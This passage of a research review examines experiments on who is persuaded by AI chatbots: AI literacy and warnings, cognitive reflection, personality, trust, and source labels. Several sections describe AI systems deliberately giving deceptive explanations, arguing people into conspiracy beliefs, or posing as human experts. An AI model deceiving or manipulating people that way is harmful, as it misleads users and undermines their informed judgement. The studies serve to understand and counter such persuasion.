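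The article's abstract also says that trust in science reduced persuasion among these people, but its results table does not support this (p = 0.535). Higher trust was associated with less change in the full sample and among people who viewed the food favourably.

All these results have a simpler explanation. The table below gives two coefficients for each trait, separated by a slash. The first is the trait's link with attitudes before the chat, and the second is its link with the change in attitudes during the chat. Both are in points of attitude per point of the trait, and an asterisk marks a change coefficient with p below 0.05.

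| Trait | Everyone | People who saw the food as risky | People who viewed it favourably |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI knowledge | −0.22 / +0.05 | −0.52 / +0.17* | +0.29 / −0.11 |
| AI experience | +0.50 / −0.25* | +0.64 / −0.22* | +0.21 / −0.11 |
| Trust in science | +0.30 / −0.21* | +0.15 / −0.03 | +0.31 / −0.17* |

In all nine cells, the two numbers have opposite signs, so a trait associated with a more favourable attitude at the start was associated with a smaller gain, and vice versa. A ceiling effect and regression to the mean would together produce this pattern even if AI knowledge, AI experience and trust had no influence on how people respond to arguments. Xi and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect to explain the result for trust in science, but the same reasoning applies to AI experience and, in reverse, to AI knowledge.

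The study can't settle the matter because it had no control group. Every participant talked to the model about the food, and the conditions differed only in how much the model knew about the person. The regression also doesn't allow the change to depend on each person's starting attitude, though doing so would have been a partial check.

The result for AI knowledge is the weakest. It would not remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the nine tests in the table, and its sign is reversed in the favourable group. The finding that AI knowledge makes people easier to persuade therefore needs a replication with a control group before it can be given much weight.

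### Why it helps to change knowledge at random

A correlation between knowing about AI and resisting its persuasion cannot alone show that AI education works, because people who know a lot about AI also tend to differ from others in age, schooling and occupation. Randomly assigning people to receive AI training makes the trained and untrained groups alike on average in these traits and in unmeasured ones, so any later difference in how much they are persuaded must come from the training or from chance.

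This is still evidence about the whole course rather than knowledge alone, because a course may also make people suspicious, hint at what the researchers hope to find, or tire people out. Researchers therefore need to check whether the people who learned more also resisted persuasion more.

### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, ran an experiment of this kind with 274 American adults in December 2025. The control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. The other group spent about 15 minutes on an interactive tutorial in which they played the part of a language model in training:

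1. In pretraining, they predicted the next word of a text, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of writing.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned to answer questions by imitating example answers.
3. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they chose between two acceptable answers according to which one a reward model (a program that scores answers by how much people would like them) rated higher.

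A score on the screen rose or fell with each choice. In the tutorial, participants also saw examples of manipulative text, produced persuasive messages about losing weight and learned how models use emotional appeals and personal information.

Each participant then interacted with one of three persuasive agents that ran on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, with no particular cause. The third, a hotel booking assistant, promoted certain hotels as "featured". Fan and colleagues counted people as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose a promoted hotel. Participants knew the payments were imaginary.

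| Scenario | Persuaded in the control group | Persuaded after the tutorial | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity donation (106 people) | 75.9% | 69.2% | 0.63 (0.24 to 1.60) |
| Request for money without a cause (76) | 32.4% | 26.2% | 0.68 (0.24 to 1.91) |
| Hotel booking (92) | 60.0% | 44.7% | 0.52 (0.22 to 1.22) |
| All three together (274) | 59.4% | 48.2% | 0.58 (0.34 to 0.99) |

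The intervals for the separate scenarios were calculated from the published standard errors. None of the three effects is statistically significant on its own, but they are similar in size. The tutorial may therefore have worked about equally well in all three scenarios, with too few people in each to detect the effect.

The overall effect is only just significant (p = 0.045), and only with the regression's statistical controls. Comparing the two percentages directly, 59.4% and 48.2%, gives a p-value of about 0.06. Using such controls is legitimate, but a result this close to the threshold could easily fail to replicate.

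People who took the tutorial reported higher AI literacy, averaging 55.2 on a scale from 10 to 70, compared with 51.4 in the control group. But people with higher scores were no less likely to be persuaded (p = 0.72), so Fan and colleagues found no sign that the tutorial worked by raising literacy.

Among the items in the literacy scale, the largest gain was in how well people thought they could explain the way a model learns from data. There was no significant gain in their confidence that they could notice or prevent an AI's influence on them. If the tutorial protected people, it may have done so by showing them that models can manipulate, rather than by teaching them how training works.

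Among the people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61). This is only weak evidence that the tutorial improved people's judgement about whom to trust, because the comparison leaves out everyone who refused to pay. The tutorial may have changed who refused, so the remaining groups may no longer be alike. Also, only 11 people in each group paid the agent with no cause.

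### A warning instead of a course

If people mainly need to know that a chatbot may be taking sides, a few sentences might protect them as much as a tutorial. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short notice in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side of an issue. The researchers call this AI literacy, but it is closer to a warning because the notice didn't explain how models work.

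In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The models argued against each participant's starting view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale.

Across the two experiments, the warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). The effect was clear in the first experiment (p = 0.001) and borderline in the second (p = 0.053). The second experiment also tested a stronger warning that told participants which side the model would argue for. It worked no better than the general warning (p = 0.86), though a comparison of two groups this size could miss a moderate difference.

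The 48% is a share of the control group's change from before to after the chat, which Orchinik and Rand note is an imperfect measure of persuasion. Since the models argued against people's starting views, some of that change was probably regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent. The warning may therefore have removed more than half of the actual persuasion. It reduced the change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

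This is the strongest evidence so far that information about AI can protect people, because the sample was large and the researchers randomly assigned who received the information. The study is still a preprint, and it doesn't show how long a warning's effect lasts or whether people would keep reading one that appeared every day.

The result fits Zaller's account, in which informed people reject opposing messages because they recognise where those messages come from. The warning gives everyone a version of that knowledge. If that is why the warning works, it should help people with little political knowledge most, since the others would already be wary. Researchers could test this by measuring participants' political knowledge before randomly assigning the warning.

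Resisting persuasion is only useful when the argument is bad. The role-playing tutorial seems to have reduced donations to a real charity about as much as payments to an agent that had no cause to support. Orchinik and Rand tested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they caution that a warning may work differently when a dialogue is about facts. The same warning might also make someone who believes a conspiracy theory less willing to accept accurate evidence against it.

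## Are reflective people harder or easier to persuade?

Someone who knows little about tax policy or language models can still notice a flaw in an argument about taxes if they stop to check it. Some people check arguments more habitually than others. Psychologists measure this habit in several ways, and experiments on AI persuasion have used three of them.

Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check an intuitive first answer. Tests of it use problems whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Scores also depend on arithmetic skill and on whether people have seen the problem before, as many who take paid surveys have.

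Need for cognition is how much a person says they enjoy effortful thinking. A typical questionnaire item is "I would prefer complex to simple problems." Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, and its questionnaires ask whether people should do so. Both measures rely on self-description, so some people will score high because they like to think of themselves as thoughtful. A person can also have one trait without the other, since someone who loves hard problems may still dislike being wrong.

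### Why reflection could work either way

The best-known theory of how thinking affects persuasion is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. Elaboration means thinking about the content of a message. In this model, people who elaborate take the "central route" and judge the arguments on their merits, while others take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as how confident or expert the speaker seems.

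The theory predicts that argument quality matters more to thoughtful people than to others, but it does not predict that they are harder to persuade overall. The table illustrates this with invented treatment effects on a 100-point scale.

| Need for cognition | Strong argument | Weak argument | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Low | 8 | 6 | 7 |

A test that pooled the two arguments would show a gap of half a point, and need for cognition would seem to make no difference. People who enjoy thinking would look easy to persuade if the test used only strong arguments, and hard to persuade if it used only weak ones.

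A language model's replies may persuade by both routes at once. A 300-word reply contains more reasons than a short one, which should appeal to people who weigh them. It also looks more thorough, which should appeal to people who don't weigh the reasons. Both groups might then change their views by similar amounts, but for different reasons.

Reflection could also make people better at defending what they already believe. Someone who is good at finding faults may look for them mainly in arguments they dislike, and so would be less persuaded by any opposing argument, strong or weak. If reflective people barely respond to a weak argument, they could be judging it well or skilfully defending their existing view, and researchers can't tell which unless they also test a strong argument.

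A direct test would randomly assign people to a strong or a weak argument for the same claim. It wouldn't need a control group, because it compares strong arguments with weak ones. With a residual standard deviation of 20 points and equal groups, about 620 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the pattern in the table, where argument quality makes a difference of 11 points in one group and 2 in the other. If the gap between those two differences were half as large, the test would need about 2,500 people, which is within the range of recent persuasion experiments.

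Whether the model's claims are true also matters. A trait that moves people further towards true and false claims alike makes them more open to influence, while one that moves them further only towards true claims makes them better judges.

### Dialogues that use accurate evidence

Experiments with language models provide little evidence on any of this. *Just the facts* reports the most relevant result, that debunking dialogues with GPT-4 had larger effects on people higher in actively open-minded thinking. The evidence mostly supported GPT-4's claims, so these people moved further toward the truth, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts for strong arguments.

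The abstract gives neither the size of this difference nor an interval. The result also doesn't show that open-minded people are better judges, because they might also have moved further if the model had argued for a false theory. The dialogue without counterevidence could have given a hint, since its arguments were weak. But each of the eight versions had only about 160 people, so only a very large difference between more and less open-minded people would have been detectable.

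Two other findings suggest that participants weighed the evidence. Among the model's tactics, only those based on reasoning statistically accounted for belief change, and the participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the model's rational, evidence-focused approach. Both findings are less convincing than a randomised comparison, because GPT-4 could adapt its tactics to what each participant wrote, and people may like to think that evidence persuaded them even when something else did.

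Costello and colleagues argued in 2024 that their GPT-4 Turbo results supported a central role for analytic thinking. They pointed out that the change in belief lasted two months, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts for the central route. The change also spread to theories the dialogue had not covered. Average belief in a set of well-known conspiracy theories was 3.1 points lower after the dialogue and 2.5 points lower two months later.

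However, they did not test thinking style as a moderator, so their argument rests on average effects. Lasting persuasion is also an unreliable sign of the central route. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the models also relied on information, but most of the effect had faded by the follow-up.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* suggests, based on an analysis of the conversations, that the model reduced belief by promoting critical thinking. This finding likewise doesn't show whether people who already think critically responded more or less than others.

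More research has examined which people believe conspiracy theories in the first place. According to *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, people low in cognitive reflection and actively open-minded thinking endorse these theories more, although some attempts to replicate the link with analytic thinking have failed.

We can't tell from this link who would give up a conspiracy theory, but it may make debunking experiments harder to interpret, because they recruit only believers. If reflective people reject most conspiracy theories, the few who believe one may have picked one with more evidence behind it. GPT-4 Turbo had less success against plausible theories, so reflective believers could look stubborn for that reason alone. Researchers can check this by comparing reflective and unreflective people who believe equally plausible theories.

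*Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* asked participants to describe their main reservation about climate change, then randomly assigned them to a model that tried to address it or to another condition, such as an unrelated chat. According to an earlier version of the abstract, 15% of the 1,947 people with reservations thought that climate change had natural causes, 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem and 8% worried about the economic effects of climate policy.

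The unrelated chat makes this design suitable for testing moderators, but the effect of thinking style may depend on what kind of reservation a person has. Someone who blames natural causes is making a factual claim that evidence can contradict, while someone who feels overwhelmed may need encouragement more than proof. A single interaction term for need for cognition would average over both kinds of people and could miss a difference among those with factual doubts.

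### Deceptive explanations

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry et al., 2024) tested how people respond when an AI is wrong. Participants rated how much they believed news headlines and received feedback from an AI. The deceptive feedback classified false headlines as true or true headlines as false, sometimes with an explanation. Moving towards the AI's verdict was therefore an error in every row of the table, whether the headline was true or false.

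The table shows how the effect on belief changed with cognitive reflection. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the reported p-values.

| Deceptive feedback | Interaction with cognitive reflection (approximate 95% interval) | p | Direction of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline called true, with explanation | −0.09 (−0.23 to 0.05) | 0.20 | Reflective people misled less |
| False headline called true, no explanation | +0.13 (−0.05 to 0.31) | 0.15 | Reflective people misled more |
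| True headline called false, with explanation | +0.16 (−0.08 to 0.40) | 0.20 | Reflective people misled less |
| True headline called false, no explanation | +0.25 (−0.09 to 0.59) | 0.15 | Reflective people misled less |

Reflection did not reliably protect people. Three of the four interactions point towards protection, but none is significant, and the intervals are compatible with a real effect in either direction. The same pair of p-values appears for false and for true headlines, although the estimates differ. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, and if it is an error, some of the intervals are wrong.

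Reflection might fail here because a news headline, unlike the bat-and-ball problem, doesn't contain everything a person needs to find the mistake. An explanation can be logical but rest on an invented fact, and careful thought won't expose that fact unless the reader knows the subject or looks it up. Even people who said they knew about a headline's subject were not clearly harder to mislead, and they may have been more likely to believe false headlines when the AI explained its verdict.

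To find out whether reflective people are better judges, researchers would also need to compare how more and less reflective people respond to honest feedback. If reflective people simply give less weight to anything an AI system tells them, deceptive feedback will mislead them less, but honest feedback will also help them less.

These results date from 2024, and current models can write more persuasive explanations. Later experiments have not settled the question, partly because many tested other traits. Aldahoul and colleagues, for example, did not preregister thinking style as a moderator for their 2026 policy chats.

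### Asking people to reflect

If reflection is partly a habit, an experimenter can prompt it. Meyer, Enders, Klofstad and colleagues (2024) tried this with 2,036 American adults in April 2024, in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*. Street epistemologists ask people how they came to believe a claim and how reliable that method is, instead of arguing with them.

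Participants first rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. For each person who rated at least one theory at 6 or above, the researchers picked the one with a rating closest to 8. They then randomly assigned one of three tasks:

- a chat with an AI that asked about the person's reasons for the belief and then about their doubts;
- a text box for writing down reservations about the theory;
- a text box for writing down reasons to believe it.

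A separate quarter of the sample wrote down reservations about an everyday belief, for example that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

Belief fell significantly after every task. No two tasks differed significantly (p-values from 0.074 to 0.915), so the chatbot had no detectable advantage over a text box. Beliefs about food fell about as much as beliefs in conspiracy theories. Meyer and colleagues conclude that reflection can weaken beliefs in general and warn that it may weaken true beliefs too.

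The experiment can't establish the first part of that conclusion, because no group rated the same claims twice without reflecting in between. The researchers had selected claims that people rated highly, so regression to the mean would lower the second ratings anyway. This would happen for claims about both food and conspiracies, whether people listed reasons for or against them.

Reflection could also explain why listing reasons in favour lowered belief. People often overestimate how well they understand something until they try to explain it, a bias psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Belief fell only slightly in the control groups of the GPT-4 Turbo experiments, so regression to the mean may have been small here too, but this study had no control group to measure it.

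Belief did not fall significantly among the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies behind events, or among those who called it "extremely important" that their view was accurate. The second result seems strange because people who care about accuracy should be the most willing to revise a belief. Meyer and colleagues suspect the question instead measured how sure people were that they were right.

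Regression to the mean could also produce both patterns. Suppose two people each rate a conspiracy theory at 8. One is strongly inclined to believe such theories and usually rates them at 8. The other usually rates them at 6 and happened to answer high that day. The second person's next rating will probably be lower, with or without reflection, while the first person's will probably stay the same. The most conspiratorial participants would then seem less affected by the task than others, even if it had no effect on anyone.

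None of this shows whether reflection changes how persuasive a model is. To test this, an experimenter could ask a random half of the participants to list their doubts before the conversation, then assign people within each half to a persuasive dialogue or an unrelated chat. The persuasive dialogues would have to include both accurate and misleading arguments, because listing doubts might make people resist the accurate ones too.

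### Personality

Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness seems the most likely to matter, because agreeable people like to get along with others and may accept an argument, or just say they do, to keep a conversation pleasant.

In the Talk2AI study (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*), 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations in spring 2025 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or a small Mistral model. People who reported more change of opinion were more agreeable and extraverted, had a higher need for cognition, and trusted language models more.

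The study had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, so it can show which people say a conversation changed their views, but not whether the conversations changed those people more. Agreeable people might report more influence after a chat about anything, because saying that a conversation made a difference is polite. The title's claim that models can persuade only susceptible people goes well beyond this evidence.

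In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) measured people's opinions before and after a conversation instead of asking them how much their opinions had changed. A representative sample of 1,000 British adults talked to GPT-5 for three to five minutes about subjects such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against, and gave it an extraverted or introverted manner.

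Opinions moved by about 0.2 points towards the model's side on a five-point scale. The movement did not vary significantly with participants' extraversion, whatever manner the model had. This study also lacked an unrelated chat for comparison, but the model's side was assigned at random, so drift in people's answers should largely cancel out. That makes the study a better test of extraversion than Talk2AI. About 500 people talked to each version of the model, which gave 80% power to detect a correlation of about 0.13, so the study could still have missed a weaker link.

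Eder and colleagues also found that participants rated the model as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but changed their opinions more when it disagreed with them. Regression to the mean probably explains part of that change. Even so, the mismatch between ratings and opinion change weakens any conclusion drawn from self-reported change, including Talk2AI's result for agreeableness. Eder and colleagues did not test whether agreeableness was related to opinion change.

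## Does trust in AI or in institutions predict who moves?

Costello and colleagues checked 11 traits in their 2024 conspiracy dialogues with GPT-4 Turbo, including age, education, religiosity, political extremism and experience with AI. Only two, trust in generative AI and trust in institutions, consistently moderated the effect. People with more of either kind of trust gave up more of their conspiracy belief.

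AI still persuaded people who distrusted it. For participants with minimal trust in AI, the causal forest estimated treatment effects from 6.7 to 13.6 points, with a median of 9.8. The range shows how the estimate varied with these participants' other traits, and is not a margin of error. The average effect across the two experiments was about 14 points, so someone with almost no trust in AI would typically move about 70% as far as the average participant.

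That gap is smaller than one might expect. Suppose two people both think a theory has an 80% chance of being true, and a model tells them that an investigation found it false. One thinks the model is right about such things nine times in ten, so she divides her odds on the theory by 9 (0.9/0.1), and her belief falls 49 points to 31%. The other thinks the model is right six times in ten, so he divides his odds by only 1.5, and his belief falls 7 points to 73%.

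Real participants differed far less, perhaps because people can assess much of an argument without trusting the speaker. They can judge whether an explanation makes sense, and they may recognise some of the facts.

### How secure the result is

With 11 traits tested, one could easily have looked like a moderator by chance. But two experiments measured trust in AI. If "consistently" means the effect was significant in both and in the same direction, the chance that at least one of the 11 traits would meet that standard by luck alone is only about 1%.

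The evidence that institutional trust predicts who changes their mind is weaker, because only the second experiment measured this trust, and did so after the dialogue. The change in belief may have increased trust, since many conspiracy theories accuse institutions of crimes. Someone who stops believing that the government staged a terrorist attack, for example, has a reason to trust the government more.

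The tables from the corrected data, which Costello and colleagues posted on Dryad in September 2026, include no estimates for either kind of trust. While *Science* was still reviewing the reanalysis, Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change. But the two trust results, like those for the other moderators, should count as provisional until someone reports them from the corrected sample.

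### No sign of it in political chats

Aldahoul and colleagues (2026) asked people, before they discussed policy with a language model, how much they trusted such models and how neutral they thought the models were. They had preregistered both measures as moderators, but neither reliably predicted how far people moved towards the model's side.

The result for neutrality is a little surprising, since someone who expects a fair summary should be less on guard than someone who expects propaganda. However, participants did not know which model they were talking to or which side it would take, so someone who trusts ChatGPT but not Grok could not act on that distinction, and only general attitudes to language models could matter.

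Trust may also matter more for facts than for policies. A dialogue debunking moon-landing conspiracy theories depends on claims that few people can check during the chat, such as how dust behaves in a vacuum. An argument for higher taxes can appeal to a value the listener already holds, so the listener can agree without trusting the model. But good policy arguments contain facts too, so this explains at most part of the difference. A researcher could test this by having the same model argue for one policy using unfamiliar statistics in some conversations and familiar values in others.

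The two teams also measured different attitudes. Costello and colleagues adapted their questions from a Pew survey about AI, while Aldahoul and colleagues asked about language models. Someone might expect AI to improve medicine and still doubt what a chatbot says about immigration.

The results may differ simply because the policy experiment could not have detected an effect as large as the one in the conspiracy dialogues. If people with minimal trust are about 1.5 standard deviations below average and move 30% less than average, each standard deviation of trust changes the treatment effect by about a fifth. In the policy chats, where the average effect was an odds ratio of 1.48, that corresponds to an interaction odds ratio of about 1.08.

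The standard errors in that experiment for interest in politics, news consumption and familiarity with language models were about 0.08 on the log-odds scale. An interaction with an odds ratio of 1.08 is about the same size. If the estimate for trust was equally precise, the experiment had only about a 17% chance of detecting that interaction, even before correcting for testing six moderators.

The chance of detecting an effect of trust was higher in the conversations where a model argued a side, because the average effect was much larger there. By the same rough reasoning, that chance was somewhat above 50% before correction. The null result is therefore some evidence that trust matters less in political arguments, but it does not contradict the conspiracy result.

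### What a trust score may stand for

Even a well-replicated interaction with trust would not show that trust itself caused the difference in persuasion. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate and then rate how credible the claims and answers were. The ratings depended mainly on the participant, and were higher among people who were younger, already knew ChatGPT, followed climate change closely or accepted the scientific consensus.

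Trust may therefore predict persuasion only because more trusting people tend to be younger, to have more practice with chatbots or to already agree with what the chatbot is likely to say.

Costello and colleagues ruled out some of these explanations. Their regression included age, education, and familiarity with and use of generative AI, and let the treatment effect vary with each. Trust still moderated the effect, so it was not simply a proxy for those traits, at least as far as a linear model can show. But the regression did not include acceptance of scientific consensus or a general willingness to take other people's word. Someone who believes teachers, doctors and newspapers may also believe a chatbot, and might have changed their mind just as much after reading the same evidence in a book.

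Trust in different sources may also affect persuasion differently. In the 2026 conversations with DeepSeek-V3 about genetically modified food, people who trusted scientists more changed their attitudes less, probably because they started with more favourable ones. When a trusted institution has already persuaded someone, there is less room for a model to change their attitude further.

### Trust measured after a conversation

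Many experimenters ask about trust only after the chat, when participants have a particular assistant to judge. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) also measured trust then, and its design helps in interpreting such ratings.

In the study, 407 people considered whether a fictional city, Harborview, should set aside a risk budget for a flood-barrier system. They read experts' recommendation to approve the budget, made a decision and said how confident they were in the experts' evaluation. They then talked to an assistant that ran on GPT-5.4 and argued against the experts. Afterwards, they decided again, updated their confidence and rated their trust in the assistant.

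The researchers wrote the arguments in advance, so every participant met the same ones. Only the delivery varied, in two ways that the researchers assigned at random:

- A warm assistant opened with praise such as "Great question" and used emojis, while a neutral one did neither.
- A contextualising assistant explained its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies, while the other gave everyone plain explanations.

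The neutral assistant with plain explanations was the most persuasive. Warmth and contextualisation each reduced the change in confidence when used alone. Using both restored it, but not above the plain assistant's level. In all four groups, most people who had approved the budget before the chat rejected it afterwards.

People who trusted the assistant more also moved more. Yazan and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether the delivery worked through trust. This method multiplies the delivery's effect on trust by the link between trust and how far people moved. The product, called the indirect effect, is meant to capture the part of the delivery's effect that passes through trust. Neither warmth nor contextualisation had a detectable indirect effect through trust.

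The delivery changed persuasion, and people who trusted the assistant more were also persuaded more, but there was no sign that the delivery worked by changing trust. This is what we would expect if people came to trust the assistant because its arguments had convinced them, or if trusting people were easier to persuade from the start and emojis did little to alter their trust. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because participants rated the assistant only after it had made its case.

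People can follow a model's advice without trusting it much. In the same experiment, people who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on it more when they revised their decisions.

Another experiment gives a more direct reason to treat trust measured after a conversation as an outcome of it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Their trust in AI afterward differed depending on which side the model had argued, and because the side was random, the conversation must have caused the difference.

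### Telling people that the chatbot is human

To test whether trust causes persuasion, researchers have to change trust before the argument starts, for example by changing who people think is speaking. Earlier research had typically found people less receptive to corrections and advice labelled as coming from AI. Costello and colleagues told participants that the arguments came from an AI, so their results might understate how persuasive the same arguments could be under a human name.

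*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested whether it matters if people think they are talking to a human or a language model. In the preregistered experiment, 955 people each described a conspiracy belief or another belief with little evidence behind it, then discussed it with a language model. According to a summary by ScienceUpFirst, the dialogues reduced people's confidence in their beliefs whether they thought the messages came from a human or from a language model. The supposed human was an expert, according to the title of an earlier version, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*.

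This rules out one simple explanation of the debunking effect, that people defer to AI because they see it as a neutral machine. The source could still make a small difference. If participants had been split evenly between the two descriptions and final ratings had a residual standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would have had 80% power only for differences of about 3.6 points or more.

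*Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI* (2026) did find a difference. The 554 participants believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19, and their starting ratings averaged about 84. The shares in the last column of the table are calculated from the published regression.

| Group | People | Average fall in belief (points) | Share counted as converted |
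|---|---|---|---|
| Told that a human was arguing | 182 | 12.9 | 18% |
| Told that an AI was arguing | 185 | 7.1 | 12% |
| Control | 187 | −0.8 | 1% |

Belief fell by 5.9 points more with the human label than with the AI label (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2). With the AI label, it still fell by 7.9 points more than in the control group (5.3 to 10.4). Conversions did not differ significantly between the two labels (p = 0.13), as one would expect when so few people in either group converted.

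Taken at face value, the AI label removed more than 40% of the effect. But the researchers changed the text along with the label. In the human condition, a second set of instructions told a model to rewrite each message as if a hurried expert had typed it. The rewriting had to:

- reduce the amount of information and avoid encyclopedic detail;
- go straight to the counterarguments, without praising or summarising the participant's view;
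- avoid rhetorical questions;
- include a few spelling and grammar mistakes.

Some of these changes could make a message more persuasive regardless of who signed it. For example, a believer may find it patronising when a chatbot calls their view understandable before arguing against it. The experiment therefore shows that a human label and a blunt human style together did better than an AI label and ordinary chatbot prose. The paper's title attributes the difference to the label alone, which the design can't establish. Two more groups, one pairing the human label with chatbot prose and the other pairing the AI label with the blunt style, would have separated the effects of label and style.

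For ethical reasons, the chatbot had to admit it was an AI if a participant asked directly. Anyone in the human condition who asked would have learned the truth, which would tend to make the label's effect look smaller than it is.

In the study's mediation analysis, perceived neutrality accounted for most of the human advantage. Participants rated the source 0.68 points more neutral in the human condition, and each extra point of neutrality was associated with a final belief 5.65 points lower. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 3.9 points, out of a total effect of 6.1.

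The first number comes from random assignment, but the second is only a correlation. People may have rated the messages' author as fair because the messages persuaded them, or as biased because they still believed in a plot. Participants who started with firmer beliefs did give lower neutrality ratings. In the policy chats, participants rated neutrality beforehand, so the chats could not have influenced their ratings, and those ratings did not reliably predict anything.

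### Telling people that the chatbot is Chinese

A cleaner test of trust would change the source and keep the instructions identical. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (April 2026) came close to this in *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*. They told some of their 403 American participants, all adults, that they would talk to DiscoveryAI, a new model from an American company, and told the others that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese company. Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o.

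Participants rated either the claim that national security requires some government surveillance or that social media makes people stupid. The scale ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, with no neutral answer. They read a description of the model, rated their trust in it and then debated it for three rounds while it argued against their initial position. The researchers removed 40 people who could not recall the description, so most of the others had presumably noticed the model's stated origin.

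Participants had less trust in the good intentions and integrity of the model labeled as Chinese (human-like trust). Their trust in how well the models worked (functionality trust) was about the same for both.

Yet people changed their attitudes by similar amounts whichever label they saw. Liu and colleagues also analysed 1,209 participant messages from the debates and found no difference between the labels in how often people conceded a point, argued back or became emotional. Equivalence tests largely supported these null results.

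One trait, collective narcissism about the United States, did predict less attitude change. Collective narcissism is the belief that one's own group is exceptional, combined with a readiness to take offence at criticism of it. No participants had an unrelated chat for comparison, so people high in this trait may simply have given steadier answers to the same question. If they did resist the arguments, suspicion of a foreign source was not the reason, because the link was as strong with the American model as with the Chinese one.

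### Would changing trust change persuasion?

In the nationality experiment, a label lowered trust, but persuasion stayed the same. This is only weak evidence that trust doesn't affect persuasion, because the expected effect was small even if it does. In the conspiracy dialogues, people with minimal trust in AI moved about 4 points less than average. If their trust was 1.5 standard deviations below average, that is about 2.7 points per standard deviation.

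If the Chinese label lowered trust by half a standard deviation, and trust caused the whole pattern in the conspiracy dialogues, the label would have reduced attitude change by about 1.3 points. An experiment with 403 people and a residual standard deviation of 20 points has 80% power only for a difference of about 5.6 points. Detecting a difference of 1.3 points would take about 7,000 people. An equivalence test with 403 people can rule out a large effect of national origin, but not one this small.

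By the same arithmetic, changing people's trust in AI would change how much it persuades them only slightly. An advertising campaign that made people half a standard deviation more suspicious of AI would be a great success by the usual standards of such campaigns. Even so, on the most favourable reading of the evidence, it would reduce a 14-point effect to a little under 13.

In Orchinik and Rand (2026), warning people that a model may present only one side had a larger proportional effect, cutting attitude change by about half. This may be because the warning concerned the model's purpose, whereas a label describes only what the model is or where it comes from. People can accept a good argument from a Chinese company's chatbot, but they have reason to discount any argument that leaves out the other side.

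In *Just the facts*, debunking dialogues with GPT-4 worked even when participants knew that the model was meant to change their minds. Those dialogues relied on checkable evidence, while the warning experiments used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. People who know that a speaker has an agenda may discount the speaker's opinions but still accept the facts presented.

Trust in AI before a conversation therefore modestly predicts who will give up a conspiracy theory, but there is little evidence that it predicts who will change their views in political arguments. Institutional trust has not had a fair test, which requires measuring it before the dialogue. Trust has not been shown to cause persuasion, and the label experiments suggest that people who distrust the source of an argument often accept the argument anyway.

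## Do age, sex, schooling, race or country matter?

Campaigns and advertisers rarely know how much someone trusts AI, but they often know the person's age, sex and country. If these traits predicted whom a language model could persuade, they would be the easiest to exploit, but they would mostly be proxies for other traits. In Wang's 2026 study of climate claims, for example, younger people found ChatGPT's answers more credible, so a difference in persuasion between age groups might come from a difference in trust.

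### Schooling and unpopular opinions

In an early audit of GPT-3, the people who liked the conversation least also changed their attitudes most. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran it between December 2021 and February 2022 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned participants to discuss either climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement with GPT-3 for six to 12 rounds. Participants rated their attitudes on a five-point scale before and after the chat. GPT-3 had no instructions to persuade anyone or to bring up the topic.

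The analysis covered 3,290 people. The researchers defined the opinion minority as the quarter who were most sceptical about climate change or least supportive of Black Lives Matter. They were less satisfied with the chat than everyone else (by 0.42 points on climate and 0.54 on Black Lives Matter) and less willing to recommend the chatbot (by 0.69 and 0.94). But their attitudes moved further than everyone else's towards accepting climate science (by 0.20 points) and supporting the movement (by 0.12).

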